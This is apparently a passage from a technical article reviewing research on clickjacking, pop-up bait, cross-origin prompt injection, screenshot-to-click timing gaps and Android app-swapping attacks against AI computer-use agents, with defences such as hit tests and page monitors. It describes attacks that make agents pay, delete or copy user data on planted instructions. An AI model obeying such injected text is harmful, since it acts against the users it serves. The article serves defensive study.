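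On a phone, an agent that sends taps by screen position would be exposed to TapTrap in much the same way as a person. Being slow doesn't necessarily help, because if the harness takes its screenshot while the new screen is transparent and taps after the animation has ended, the tap still goes to the new screen. A harness could check which app is in the foreground before each tap, and stop if it isn't the app in the screenshot. Turning off Android's animations, as developers often do on phones used for automated testing, should also make the hidden screen appear at once.

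## Do agents that read screenshots click through disguised interfaces?

Researchers have tricked agents into clicking an invisible payment form, as well as visible pop-ups and planted icons. When the form is invisible, the model picks the right button, but the browser sends the click to the form instead. A pop-up gets the model to pick the wrong target, and the browser delivers the click where the model aimed it. Framing headers can help only against the invisible form.

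### What a screenshot leaves out

A browser tracks each element's stacking order, transparency, and frame, as well as where each frame came from. It uses this information to draw the page and determine what a click hits, but a screenshot contains only the resulting colors.

| What the browser knows | What the screenshot contains |
|---|---|
| Stacking order at each point | One final color |
| Frame boundaries | Nothing, unless the page draws a border |
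| The origin of each frame | At most the address bar, which shows only the outermost page's origin |
| Invisible elements | Nothing |

The arithmetic of transparency shows why a better model can't recover a hidden target. For an element with opacity a, the browser mixes two colors:

color on screen = a × element's color + (1 − a) × color behind it

When an element's opacity a is 0, its color doesn't affect the screenshot, so a transparent payment form and a transparent "delete all" button both produce the same screenshot as no element at all. When a is 0.01, black text on a white background lowers the brightness from 255 to about 252. The screenshot includes that difference, but a model is unlikely to notice it.

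A disguised interface can mislead an agent that can't tell where an element came from, even when nothing is transparent. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that agents view pages in forms meant for other users, with screenshots meant for people and the page's code meant for scripts. In both, an advert's "Continue" button can look just like the site's own. Labeling each frame with its origin would only partly solve this, because a script from another company can add elements directly to the outer page, and the browser then treats them as the site's own. Iqbal traced elements on 1,270 real pages to the scripts that had created or changed them. The browser's usual labels assigned 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself.

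### Operator and the hidden payment form

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried classic clickjacking on Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. They built a blog landing page with one visible button, "Enter the blog", and lined the button up with a hidden payment form from another site. In a logged-in browser session, they asked Operator to "enter the blog and summarize the latest post".

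Operator clicked the only button it could see. The hidden form received the click and submitted a simulated payment, and Operator never asked the user to confirm. An agent can ask for confirmation before paying only if it can tell that a click will make a payment, and this button appeared to open a blog. A confirmation page from the payment site would have helped only if it opened in the main window or a new one, because it would also have been invisible inside the hidden frame.

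This was a constructed demonstration, and Jones and colleagues give no success rate, so it shows only that Operator could fall for the trick, not how often. A success rate would mostly have measured how reliably Operator clicks the button it is told to click, so a more capable agent might well be fooled more often. The researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, and the Operator team has since added mitigations. The result describes an agent from mid-2025 and may not hold for OpenAI's current products.

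The paper attributes the problem to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which the page changes after the agent has looked at it. That explanation doesn't fit this demonstration very well, since nothing on the page had to change. The form could have been there all along, and a new screenshot taken just before the click would have shown the same harmless-looking button. The paper's other explanation, that agents don't check whether a button does what its label says, seems to fit better.

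Jones and colleagues did not test framing headers in this case, but either `frame-ancestors 'none'` or `X-Frame-Options: DENY` from the payment site would probably have stopped the attack. Operator's click would then have reached only the blog. The values `'self'` and `SAMEORIGIN` would also have worked, because the blog was on a different origin. This assumes that the hidden form was in a frame, as the paper's description of an embedded cross-origin element suggests. If the attacker had instead copied the form into the blog page and made it submit to the payment site, the headers would not have applied, and the payment site would have needed the unguessable tokens that stop cross-site request forgery.

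### Pop-ups that agents can read

Visible bait works more like a confidence trick, because hit testing works correctly and the click lands on the element the model chose. Huang and colleagues would class this as persuasion, not clickjacking.

The best-known early test comes from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024). The pop-ups had a headline that summarized the user's own task, such as "UPDATE USERNAME TO THOMAS". An instruction to click at particular coordinates appeared below it, along with a banner reading "OK" to make the image look like a button. Some of the agents also read a text description of the page's structure, so the researchers repeated the message there.

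"Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups" tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks with adversarial pop-ups added to the screen. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Agents that worked from plain screenshots clicked it in about 93%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not solve the problem.

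These models are now old, and the test favored the attacker. It assumed the attacker knew what the user had asked the agent to do, which a real advertiser normally wouldn't. Clicking a pop-up also neither closed it nor opened another page, so a confused agent could click the same one repeatedly, and every click counted.

Zhang and colleagues changed the pop-up one part at a time to find out what made it work. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots:

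| Version of the pop-up | Share of steps in which the agent clicked it |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% |
| Headline replaced with a virus warning | 90.0% |
| "OK" replaced with "ADVERTISEMENT" | 66.5% |
| Headline based on a guess at the user's task | 53.9% |
| "Please click here" instead of coordinates | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to poor aim rather than good judgment. Models at the time often struggled to work out the coordinates of a spot in an image, and the original pop-up gave them the coordinates. Newer models have mostly lost this accidental protection. In a 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right target in 98% of unaltered screenshots, although the researchers had chosen screenshots that two other models could already handle.

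### Planted icons

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested agents by adding ordinary icons to screenshots as bait. The bait contained no instructions because, they argue, models increasingly recognize malicious text.

A helper model received the screenshot, the task and the position of the correct target, then suggested an icon and where to put it. A program found the closest match in a collection of real interface elements and pasted it into the screenshot. Rules limited how much the icon could overlap the target or resemble it. If the tested model still clicked correctly, the search kept the most promising version and added more icons, for up to five rounds of three attempts each. For comparison, the researchers also scattered random icons across the screenshots.

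The table gives results for three of the 19 models, using icons that the researchers had developed against UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

| Tested model | Missed the target with random icons | Missed the target with chosen icons | Clicked a chosen icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 3% | 22% | 15% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 8% | 33% | 24% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23% | 52% | 23% |

Random icons sometimes made a model miss its target, but the models almost never clicked them. The chosen icons attracted clicks, so they did more than clutter the screen. Icons developed against GUI-Owl-7B gave similar results, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need access to the model the victim uses.

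The 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the share of screenshots for which the search found a working arrangement within 15 attempts. After the first round of three, it was 7%. An attacker with only one chance would presumably do worse. The test also used still images, so the models couldn't notice a mistake in the next screenshot. Yang and colleagues could also put icons anywhere on the screen, which an advertiser who controls one frame can't do. Their study is good evidence of a weakness in how models find things in pictures, but a poor estimate of the danger on an ordinary website. The fall from 86% to 22% doesn't measure progress since 2024 either, because the first figure counts steps and the second counts screenshots.

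More recently, Iqbal added attacks to the third-party content of 1,091 real pages. With a conventional planner, 73.1% of the attacks got through. Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time, so that the text of one element can't influence a decision about another. With INTACT, only 12.8% got through, and those could only trigger a request for the user's consent. The test measured what the agents planned to do, so it doesn't show how well a model would spot bait in an image. But it suggests that persuasive content remains a serious problem in late 2026, and that the way the harness presents a page matters a great deal.

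### How agents compare with people

None of these studies tested people and agents on the same page. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assumed that experienced users would ignore their pop-ups. Any comparison must therefore rely mainly on how each attack works, and Huang and colleagues' three conditions for a genuine click are a useful way to organize it.

People and agents are about equally vulnerable to attacks on target display integrity, since neither can see a transparent target. A person may have a slight advantage from context, such as remembering that the link to the blog came from a suspicious email, which an agent given only an instruction wouldn't know.

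Attacks on pointer integrity should work less well on an agent than on a person. Suppose a page hides the real cursor and draws a false one 400 pixels to its left. A "skip this ad" link is at (300, 200), and a button that turns on the webcam is at (700, 200). A person who moves the false cursor over the link and clicks will press the webcam button, because the real cursor is there. An agent that clicks by absolute coordinates sends its click to (300, 200) and hits the link.

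The agent loses this advantage if its harness lets it move the pointer by a relative amount or click wherever the pointer is. It would then have to steer by the cursor in the screenshot, as a person does. Huang and colleagues note that images a browser makes of its own page don't include the real cursor. In such a screenshot, the model would see only the false cursor.

Absolute coordinates don't protect typing either. Huang and colleagues describe strokejacking, in which a page invites the victim to type in a visible box and briefly moves the keyboard focus to a hidden frame, which then receives the victim's keystrokes. A harness often sends text without a position, so the text goes to whichever element has the focus. If an agent enters a whole sentence in one action, it can't notice the change until its next screenshot, whereas a person might see letters going missing.

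Attacks on temporal integrity, which change the interface just before a click, are a bigger problem for agents than for people, because the model can't react to anything that happens after the screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose the right coordinates for a "Place Order" button but clicked a window that the attacker had since brought to the front.

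### Instructions from inside a frame

In classic clickjacking, the attacker controls the outer page and the target is in a frame. Agents make the reverse arrangement dangerous too. In a form of prompt injection, an agent may mistake text in an attacker's frame for an instruction and act on the page around it.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers, meaning browsers with an AI agent built in or added as an extension. They wanted to know whether the agents respected the boundary set by the same-origin policy, which stops a script from reading another origin's page.

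In tests run in January and February 2026, ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet read the contents of frames from other origins. Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode did not, and neither did Atlas with Agent Mode turned off.

Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome seemed to see cross-origin frames only as pictures, since they missed text scrolled out of view inside them. Both could read hidden elements elsewhere on a page, but an agent that sees a cross-origin frame only as a picture can't read the labels on an invisible payment form inside it. The agent could still detect the transparent frame by checking the outer page's code.

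An agent that can read a frame and act on the page around it gives an advertiser a way past the same-origin policy. Suppose mail.example shows an advert from ads.example in a frame. The advert's script can't read the user's messages, but the advertiser can include text instructing the agent to copy them into a form inside the advert. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that this kind of theft worked on Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions between the outer page and the frame.

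Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had the access needed for such an attack, but did not find an instruction those agents would obey, though they hadn't tried to write a sophisticated one. They say OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. The study is therefore stronger evidence about what the agents can reach than about how easily an attacker can control them.

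The advert could also contain text telling the agent to click "Delete account" on the outer page. If the agent complies, it clicks a visible button at the correct coordinates. Nothing covers the button and the outer page isn't in a frame, so neither framing headers nor a visibility check would stop the click.

The header frame-ancestors controls who may embed a page, not what that page embeds:

| Outer page | Framed page | Effect of `frame-ancestors 'none'` on bank.example |
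|---|---|---|
| evil.example | bank.example | The browser keeps the bank's page out of the frame |
| bank.example | ads.example | None, because the bank is not the page in the frame |

For the second arrangement, CSP has a separate directive, frame-src, which limits the origins a page may load in its frames. A bank could use it to exclude all adverts. A news site that depends on advertising would have to allow its advertising network, and the directive can't filter adverts by their text.

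The browser can also restrict what the agent sees. According to Iqbal, Chrome's agent hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task. But when a third-party script writes text directly into the outer page, that text has the site's own origin, so it passes the filter.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that agentic browsers often violated the policy by moving data between origins, even when nobody was attacking them. They propose a system, SOPGuard, to enforce the policy on the agent itself. Deciding what to block can be difficult because people also ask agents to move data between sites, for example to copy a flight time from an airline's page into a calendar.

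## What happens when the page changes between the screenshot and the click?

The Forbes homepage loads some adverts after the rest of the page. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a screenshot before such an advert appears and decides to click on an article. While the model is working out its reply, the advert loads and covers part of the spot the agent has chosen. The click lands on the advert and opens the advertiser's site, even though nobody has attacked the agent. A person would probably have seen the advert appear and held back.

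An agent that clicks a position it chose from an earlier screenshot has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, which programmers have long had to avoid when handling files. For example, a program with special privileges checks that a user is allowed to open the file at a path, then opens whatever is at that path. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace the file with a link to one the user may not read. Operating systems let programs avoid this by referring to the opened file itself instead of its path, or by combining the check and the use into one step. A screen position has the same weakness as a file path, because what is there can change before the agent clicks.

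Jiang and colleagues define the flaw by comparing the page at two moments. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and s_u its state when the agent's action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Suppose an agent chooses to click at (640, 420), where the screenshot showed a "Continue reading" button. If a cookie banner then appears at the bottom of the window, the click still lands on that button. If a subscription form opens in the middle of the window, the click might land on "Subscribe" instead. An agent that had chosen "button 14" from a list would still be referring to "Continue reading".

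The hidden payment form that fooled Operator doesn't need this flaw, because a click can refer to the hidden button at both moments.

### How long the gap lasts

Wenpeng Xu measured the observation-to-action gap, the time between a screenshot and the input that follows it, in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. Claude Opus 4.6 worked on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, while the harness logged the time of each screenshot and input. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

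Phone agents have similar gaps. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) timed five Android agents on three tasks each and found average gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, at least ten times a person's typical reaction time.

Both measurements come from small tests of particular models and harnesses. A faster model would shorten the gap, but a harness that uses a remote model would still have to send the screenshot and wait for an answer.

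### Ten agents on pages that change

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark called DynWeb to measure how often such changes mislead agents. It has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule. They added five cases on real websites and tested ten open-source agents, including sample software from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The cases involve three kinds of change. In the first, the layout changes, as when a subscription form covers a link or a rotating banner on eBay moves on to another product. In the second, a value changes while the buttons stay where they are. For example, the price of a plane ticket rises from $500 to $700, and the agent has instructions to buy only at $600 or less. In the third, something expires, such as a one-time password.

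| What changes | Number of cases | Agent-E, Browser-Use and WebVoyager | The other seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | Passed all | Failed all |
| A value | 7 | Failed all | Failed all |
| Something expires | 2 | Failed all | Failed all |

The three agents that passed the layout cases use element-bound clicks. Such a click reaches its element if the element is still there, and otherwise normally fails without hitting anything else. Another agent, Midscene, failed every layout case. It receives a structured description of the page but clicks by coordinates, which shows that the method of clicking matters more than what the model can read.

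Binding clicks to page elements doesn't help in the plane ticket example, because the agent clicks the correct "Buy" button but the price has changed since the screenshot. A dishonest seller could exploit this by raising the price a few seconds after the page opens.

The 125 failures in 140 combinations of agent and case overstate the security problem. Two of the real-world cases ask for the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and the agent fails if the price has moved by the time it answers. A person reading out the price could fail in the same way. The expiry cases mostly show that agents are slow. The five layout cases are better evidence about misdirected clicks, although the researchers timed the artificial pages to change while the agents were thinking. They also report only whether each agent failed, not how often.

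Framing headers don't address these cases, since the page that changes is the one the agent is visiting. Before agents existed, W3C (2014) had already noted in its draft specification for user-interface security that X-Frame-Options could not prevent timing attacks that use several windows instead of frames.

### Watching the page while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues propose a defense that records changes to the page between the screenshot and the click. When the harness observes the page, it starts two standard browser tools. MutationObserver reports added or removed elements, new text, and changes to selected attributes, such as whether a button is enabled. ResizeObserver reports changes in the size of visible elements. Just before clicking, the harness checks for reports, and if there are any, it cancels the click and alerts the user.

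The researchers added this monitor to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the monitor, and none did with it. Instructing the model to be careful about page updates made no difference.

The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The page could still change unnoticed in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. If the model takes 10 seconds to act on a screenshot, the monitor cuts the attacker's opportunity from 10 seconds to about 0.13, making it about 77 times shorter.

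It is also hard to hit. Suppose the model's thinking time varies evenly between 10 and 15 seconds, and the attacker knows this range but not the exact time. The best chance of landing a change in the remaining window is:

0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%

The formula predicts about 26 successes in 1,000 attempts. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who always changed the page after 13 seconds succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts, and one who chose a random time succeeded three times. The usable part of the window may be shorter than 0.13 seconds, or the thinking time may vary more than the formula assumes. Changing the page too early, before the check, also alerts the user, so an attacker can't keep trying unnoticed.

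The perfect score warrants some caution because the researchers counted a canceled click as a success for the defense. A monitor that canceled every click would have scored just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as an advert refreshing, can trigger their monitor. They don't report how often it would interrupt an agent on ordinary websites. For a product, that matters at least as much as the 0.05 seconds.

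The monitor covers frames from the page's own origin but can't inspect frames from other origins, where a payment widget might change its amount. A CSS animation can also move an element already in the page without editing the page's structure or changing any element's size. Neither tool would necessarily report that, so an attacker might be able to slide an existing layer under the click. The researchers did not test this.

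A complete solution would need the browser to check the page and click in one step. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent submit a click with a condition, such as the identity and position of the intended button. The browser would click only if the condition still held. They also suggest a command that briefly freezes part of a page. No browser currently offers either feature to agents in general.

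### Attacks from the same computer

Xu assumes an attacker much more powerful than a hostile website, one who already runs software in the user's desktop session, perhaps because the user installed a malicious app. In X11, the window system Xu used, such a program can normally read the screen and send its own clicks, so it hardly needs an agent to do harm. The results are mainly useful as a test of how an agent behaves when the screen changes.

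Xu tried three attacks on three models, triggering each about one second after the screenshot. In the first, an attacker's window covered the screen. In the second, a hidden window came to the front over a shop's "Place Order" button. In the third, the attacker's software activated a transparent layer inside the shop's page, which sent the order form to the attacker when the agent clicked.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
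|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Window raised over the button | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Transparent layer in the page | 100% | 91% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 45 attempts. Xu had placed the attacker's window where Claude clicked, and it reached only to 295 pixels from the top of the screen. Qwen usually clicked between 300 and 316 pixels from the top, just below the window. A slightly taller window would probably have caught those clicks, so the low numbers in the second row aren't evidence that GPT-4o and Qwen noticed the window.

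The full-screen window redirected Claude's clicks in 67% of attempts (30 of 45). The other 15 are also hard to read as resistance, because a window that covers everything should catch any click. Each of the three tasks had 15 attempts, so perhaps one task didn't lead to a click. Smaller windows in a corner or the center of the screen never redirected Claude's clicks.

A real attacker would have to estimate when the agent takes the screenshot, but the estimate can be rough. The gap between the screenshot and the click averages 6.51 seconds, so a change made one second after the screenshot would still come about 5.5 seconds before the average click.

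The transparent layer doesn't depend on timing, because the screenshot would have looked the same if the layer had been active from the beginning. A hostile site can't insert such a layer into a shop's page, and a framing header stops the site from framing the shop instead.

### Comparing the screen before the click

Xu's defense takes a second screenshot immediately before the click and compares it with the first. The comparison focuses on a 160-by-160-pixel square around the click position and calculates a similarity score for that square, where 1 means the images are identical. The defense cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. In Xu's tests, harmless changes scored above 0.97, the full-screen attack scored about 0.63, and the window raised over the button averaged 0.54.

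It then checks the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have noticeably changed. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is about 4,150 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. Finally, it compares lists of open windows and looks for new ones with words such as "security" or "alert" in their titles.

The comparison stopped all 180 of the visible attacks on Claude and added less than 0.1 seconds to each click. Only the two picture checks detected these attacks. Comparing the lists of windows couldn't reveal the window raised over the button, because that window was already open, though hidden, when the agent took its first screenshot. An attacker could also evade the check for suspicious words by giving a window a different title.

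The defense canceled only one click in 45 against the transparent layer, and an unrelated animation on the page caused that cancellation. The layer doesn't change the pixels, and the browser treats it as part of the page rather than as a new window. Detecting it requires checking which element lies under the click point.

Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The test also used a nearly static desktop, where less than 0.05% of the pixels changed per second. A playing video or a rotating banner could exceed the 0.2% limit at every step, and the agent would then be unable to click anything on that page.

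### Swapping apps on a phone

Android normally prevents one app from pressing buttons in another. But the app on the screen can open a different app without special permission, and an agent's tap goes to whichever app is in front when the tap arrives. Qian and colleagues exploit both behaviors in an attack they call action rebinding.

In one example, a user asks an agent to write a note in a notes app that an attacker controls. The agent takes a screenshot, which shows a button for a new note. While the model processes the screenshot, the notes app opens a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is in the same place. The agent taps that spot to create a note and buys the item instead. The attacker can find the button's position in advance on a similar phone.

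The researchers tested six open-source agents on 15 tasks, such as sending a text message, installing an app or turning on a VPN. They report that redirecting a single tap worked every time. An attacker could lead two of the agents through all 15 tasks, and each of the others through at least ten.

Longer attacks exploit an agent's attempts to resume its task. When the agent notices that it is in the wrong app, it often reopens the notes app, which gives the attacker another chance. Android usually keeps the other app as the agent left it, so the attacker can continue from the same screen. Three of the five agents tested on this always returned to the notes app, and the other two did so 45.7% of the time. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent returned immediately without examining what had happened.

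Confirmation dialogs were more of an obstacle to the attack, since the agent could see them in its next screenshot. When a dialog asked whether to delete all the selected files, agents accepted it in only 1 of 60 trials. When the researchers had the notes app first display a message saying that the phone's cache was full and needed clearing, agents accepted the dialog in 34 of 60 trials. The paper's introduction describes this as an increase from 0% to 100%, but that was true of only one of the six agents, AutoGLM. This part of the attack works by persuasion, so a faster agent would not necessarily avoid it.

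The attacker's app must be on the phone, and the user must ask the agent to use it. The app needs none of the permissions that protect text messages or the camera. Some of the longer attacks need permission to show notifications, which one security scanner flagged as dangerous. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal detected the app, presumably because opening another app is normal behavior.

Qian and colleagues say action rebinding differs fundamentally from clickjacking because it hides nothing. TapTrap, by contrast, makes the new screen transparent, but the pop-up in Huang and colleagues' double-click test was fully visible and worked because people had no time to react. Action rebinding gives the attacker several seconds instead of a fraction of a second. A person looking at the phone would see the shopping app open, so Qian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first check whether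 an agent is in control, for instance by detecting that the phone is lying perfectly still.

### Why browser dialogs ignore early clicks

Browsers have had to deal with badly timed clicks for more than twenty years. *Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes a page that asks visitors to type "only" to show that they are human. When a visitor types the "n", the page tries to install software and the browser opens a dialog. Typing the "y" then presses the dialog's "Yes" button. In another version, the first click of a double-click opens the dialog and the second accepts it.

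Firefox responded by keeping the dialog's button inactive for three seconds. Some users thought the delay was meant to make them read the dialog, so they set it to zero. Ruderman pointed out that experienced users were the most vulnerable, because they type and double-click faster than they can react to something unexpected.

The delay works because a person needs time to notice a dialog, recognize it and stop a movement already begun. A click in the first few hundred milliseconds can't be a deliberate response to the dialog, so the browser can safely ignore it. The delay barely slows people who mean to click, because they need time to read the dialog and move the mouse anyway.

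Browsers now use shorter delays for most dialogs:

| Browser | Type of dialog | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Dialog boxes and other small prompts | About 0.5 seconds |
| Chrome | Large security warnings | 3 seconds |
| Firefox | Permission prompts | 0.5 seconds |
| Firefox | Security dialogs | 1 second |

The Chrome figures come from Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, which describes three seconds as long enough for users to notice a warning without disrupting normal use too much. For small prompts, code from Chromium (2018) sets the delay to the longest pause the computer is set to allow within a double-click. It also ignores any click that comes within that time of the previous one, so rapid clicking doesn't get through when the delay ends.

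The right length for the delay is partly a matter of judgment. In Mozilla's 2017 bug report *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification*, a developer worried that half a second was too short. He saw no reason for Firefox to have two different delays because "reaction time is reaction time". Tenable's administrator guide *6.12 Set Delay for Enabling Security Sensitive Dialog Boxes* recommends raising Firefox's delay from one second to two. Ruderman thought a safe minimum would be hard to find, since an experiment would have to distract people as skillfully as an attacker could.

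As with DoubleClickjacking, the delay before a prompt accepts clicks must not run out while the user can't see the prompt, so Firefox restarts the delay when its window becomes active again. NVD's *CVE-2023-6206 Detail* describes a flaw in which the screen faded to black when Firefox left full-screen mode, for about as long as the delay on permission prompts. A prompt could therefore be ready to accept clicks almost as soon as the user saw it.

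### What half a second does against an agent

If a dialog appears after an agent takes a screenshot, the agent won't see it until its next screenshot, and the delay can run out before the model is able to respond to it.

Suppose the gap lasts G seconds, the dialog appears r seconds after the screenshot, and the browser ignores clicks for the first d seconds. When the click arrives, the dialog has been on the screen for G − r seconds. The browser accepts the click if:

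G − r ≥ d

A delay of d seconds therefore protects the agent only if the dialog appears in the last d seconds of the gap. With a 0.5-second delay and Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds, that happens about 8% of the time (0.5 / 6.51). The table gives the same calculation for other delays.

| Delay | Share of the shortest gap (3.18 s) | Share of the average gap (6.51 s) | Share of the longest gap (13.23 s) |
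|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 second | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 seconds | 94% | 46% | 23% |

These percentages would be the chance of protection if the dialog appeared at a random moment during the gap, but an attacker can choose the moment and has good reason to choose an early one. If the dialog appears one second after the screenshot, it has been visible for 5.51 seconds when an average click arrives, so even the three-second delay has ended.

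The attacker doesn't need to know exactly when the agent takes its screenshot. In Qian and colleagues' tests, agents took the screenshot at most 3.84 seconds after the attacker's app opened, on average, and tapped no sooner than 4.60 seconds after it opened, on average. An app that always waited 4 seconds would therefore have made its swap between the average screenshot and tap times for every agent. Even a defensive half-second delay on taps after the swap would have ended 0.1 seconds before the fastest agent's average tap. Individual runs vary, so some attempts would fail, but an attacker who knew which agent the victim used could choose a better time.

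The danger from the browser's own dialogs depends on how the harness clicks. If it clicks through the operating system, it can hit a permission prompt. If it sends the click to the web page through the browser's automation interface, the click should not reach a prompt that lies outside the page. Either method can hit a website's own dialog.

### How long a payment widget would have to wait

The payment widget described earlier uses Intersection Observer to accept clicks only after it has been continuously visible for 800 milliseconds. To protect an agent, this delay would have to be long enough to guarantee that the widget was in the screenshot the model used to choose the click.

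Its visible time when the click arrives is:

visible time = time from the widget's appearance to the screenshot + gap

The widget was in the screenshot only if, by the time of the click, it had been visible for at least as long as the gap between the screenshot and the click. If it appeared after the screenshot, it had been visible for less time than that.

| Widget appears | Visible time at the click, with a 6.5-second gap | In the screenshot? | Result with a 0.8-second wait | Result with a 6.5-second wait |
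|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before the screenshot | 8.5 seconds | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1 second after the screenshot | 5.5 seconds | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| 6 seconds after the screenshot | 0.5 seconds | No | Rejected | Rejected |

The widget has no record of how long the gap was, so its wait would have to cover the longest likely gap. A wait of 6.51 seconds would be too short whenever the agent was slower than average. A wait of 13.23 seconds would have covered all ten of Xu's gap measurements but not the slowest Android agent, whose gaps averaged 15.43 seconds on one task. In one of Xu's later trials, Qwen took 35.2 seconds.

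The widget must also have stayed in the same place. Suppose the screenshot shows a "Continue" button at (640, 420) and the payment widget further down the page. The model chooses "Continue", and the outer page then moves the widget up until its "Pay" button is at (640, 420). The widget has been visible the whole time, so it would pass the test. Intersection Observer doesn't count such a shift as a loss of visibility, so the widget would need another signal to detect the move. The widget should also restart the wait if the recipient or the amount changes.

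A long wait is little inconvenience on a checkout page where customers spend half a minute entering an address while the widget is in view. It would be intolerable for a "Like" button, or for a payment form that opens only when the customer is ready to pay. People would have to wait more than 13 seconds because of a weakness specific to agents, unless the widget could reliably detect that no agent was involved.

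With a wait of 13.23 seconds, the widget would also reject intended clicks from fast agents. Suppose an agent takes its first screenshot one second after the widget appears and clicks 3.18 seconds later. The widget rejects this click, although the agent saw the widget and meant to pay. If the agent keeps trying at the same pace, its clicks arrive after 4.18, 8.36, 12.54 and 16.72 seconds, and only the fourth one works. A message such as "Ready in 9 seconds" would let the agent wait instead of calling the model repeatedly.

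Requiring two clicks could avoid the need to guess how much time passes between the screenshot and the click. Chromium's guidance already recommends two clicks in different places for permission prompts, because it is harder to trick a person twice. With an agent, two clicks help because the harness normally takes a screenshot between them. After the first click, the widget would show the amount and a second button elsewhere. If it then stayed visible and in place until the second click, it must have been in the screenshot that led to that click, however long the model took. The widget would cancel the payment if anything covered or moved it during that time.

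Requiring two clicks without that rule would not be enough. Qian and colleagues' longer attacks redirected a series of taps by swapping apps each time, and a web page could do the same by covering and uncovering a widget. The rule also depends on the harness, because one that sends several clicks from a single screenshot could deliver the second before the model has seen the amount.

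## What can the agent's software check before it clicks?

Comparing screenshots can reveal that a page has changed, but the hidden payment form that fooled Operator didn't need to change anything. To catch it, the harness has to find out which element would receive the click. The browser works this out for every click, and a harness with access to the browser can check it before clicking.

### Looking up the element under a point

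The built-in browser function `document.elementFromPoint(x, y)` returns the element that would receive a click at a given position in the window, without clicking it. Like a real click, it finds elements with zero opacity and skips those with `pointer-events: none`. If an attacker has laid a transparent payment frame over a decoy, the function returns the frame even though the screenshot shows the decoy.

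A script in the outer page can't continue the search inside a cross-origin frame, because the same-origin policy blocks access to the framed page. The script can read the address that the outer page gave the frame, but the frame may have since navigated to a different site.

A harness that controls the browser can look further. In Chrome, it can use the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the interface behind the browser's developer tools. The CDP command `DOM.getNodeForLocation` returns identifiers for the element at a position and for the frame that contains it. Chrome usually runs cross-site frames in separate processes, and the command doesn't search inside frames that run in another process. To search one, the harness has to connect to the frame's process, convert the position into the frame's coordinates and run the command again. It can then identify the actual button, its label and the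 origin of the page loaded in the frame.

Connecting to frames this way works on real websites. Iqbal did it on 1,270 pages and captured the contents of 15,854 of their 15,968 cross-origin frames. The other 114 closed before the software reached them.

The harness shouldn't run `elementFromPoint` in the same script environment as the page, because a hostile page can replace the function with one that always returns the decoy. The harness can avoid this problem by using CDP or an isolated script environment, which browsers provide for extensions and automation tools.

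The harness should also move the pointer into place before the hit test, because a page can detect the pointer's arrival and bring a hidden frame forward before the click. A hit test run before the move would miss this change.

### Playwright's check

Playwright, a browser automation tool used by many agents, does its own hit test. When a program tells it to click a particular element, Playwright waits until the element is visible, enabled and no longer moving. It then checks that the element "receives events" at the click point. If another element would receive the click, Playwright retries until it times out, then reports which element was in the way.

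This check would stop the attack on "Enter the blog" if the harness specified the button as the target. Playwright would find the payment frame at the click point and would not click. It also would not click if the attacker had covered the frame with an opaque decoy that let clicks through, because any click there would still go to the frame.

Playwright skips the check for raw coordinate clicks. The command `page.mouse.click(640, 420)` moves the pointer to that position and clicks without naming an element, so Playwright has nothing to compare with the result of a hit test. A developer can also turn the check off for named elements with the option `force: true`. They might do this when a chat bubble keeps blocking clicks, but it also removes the protection against hidden frames.

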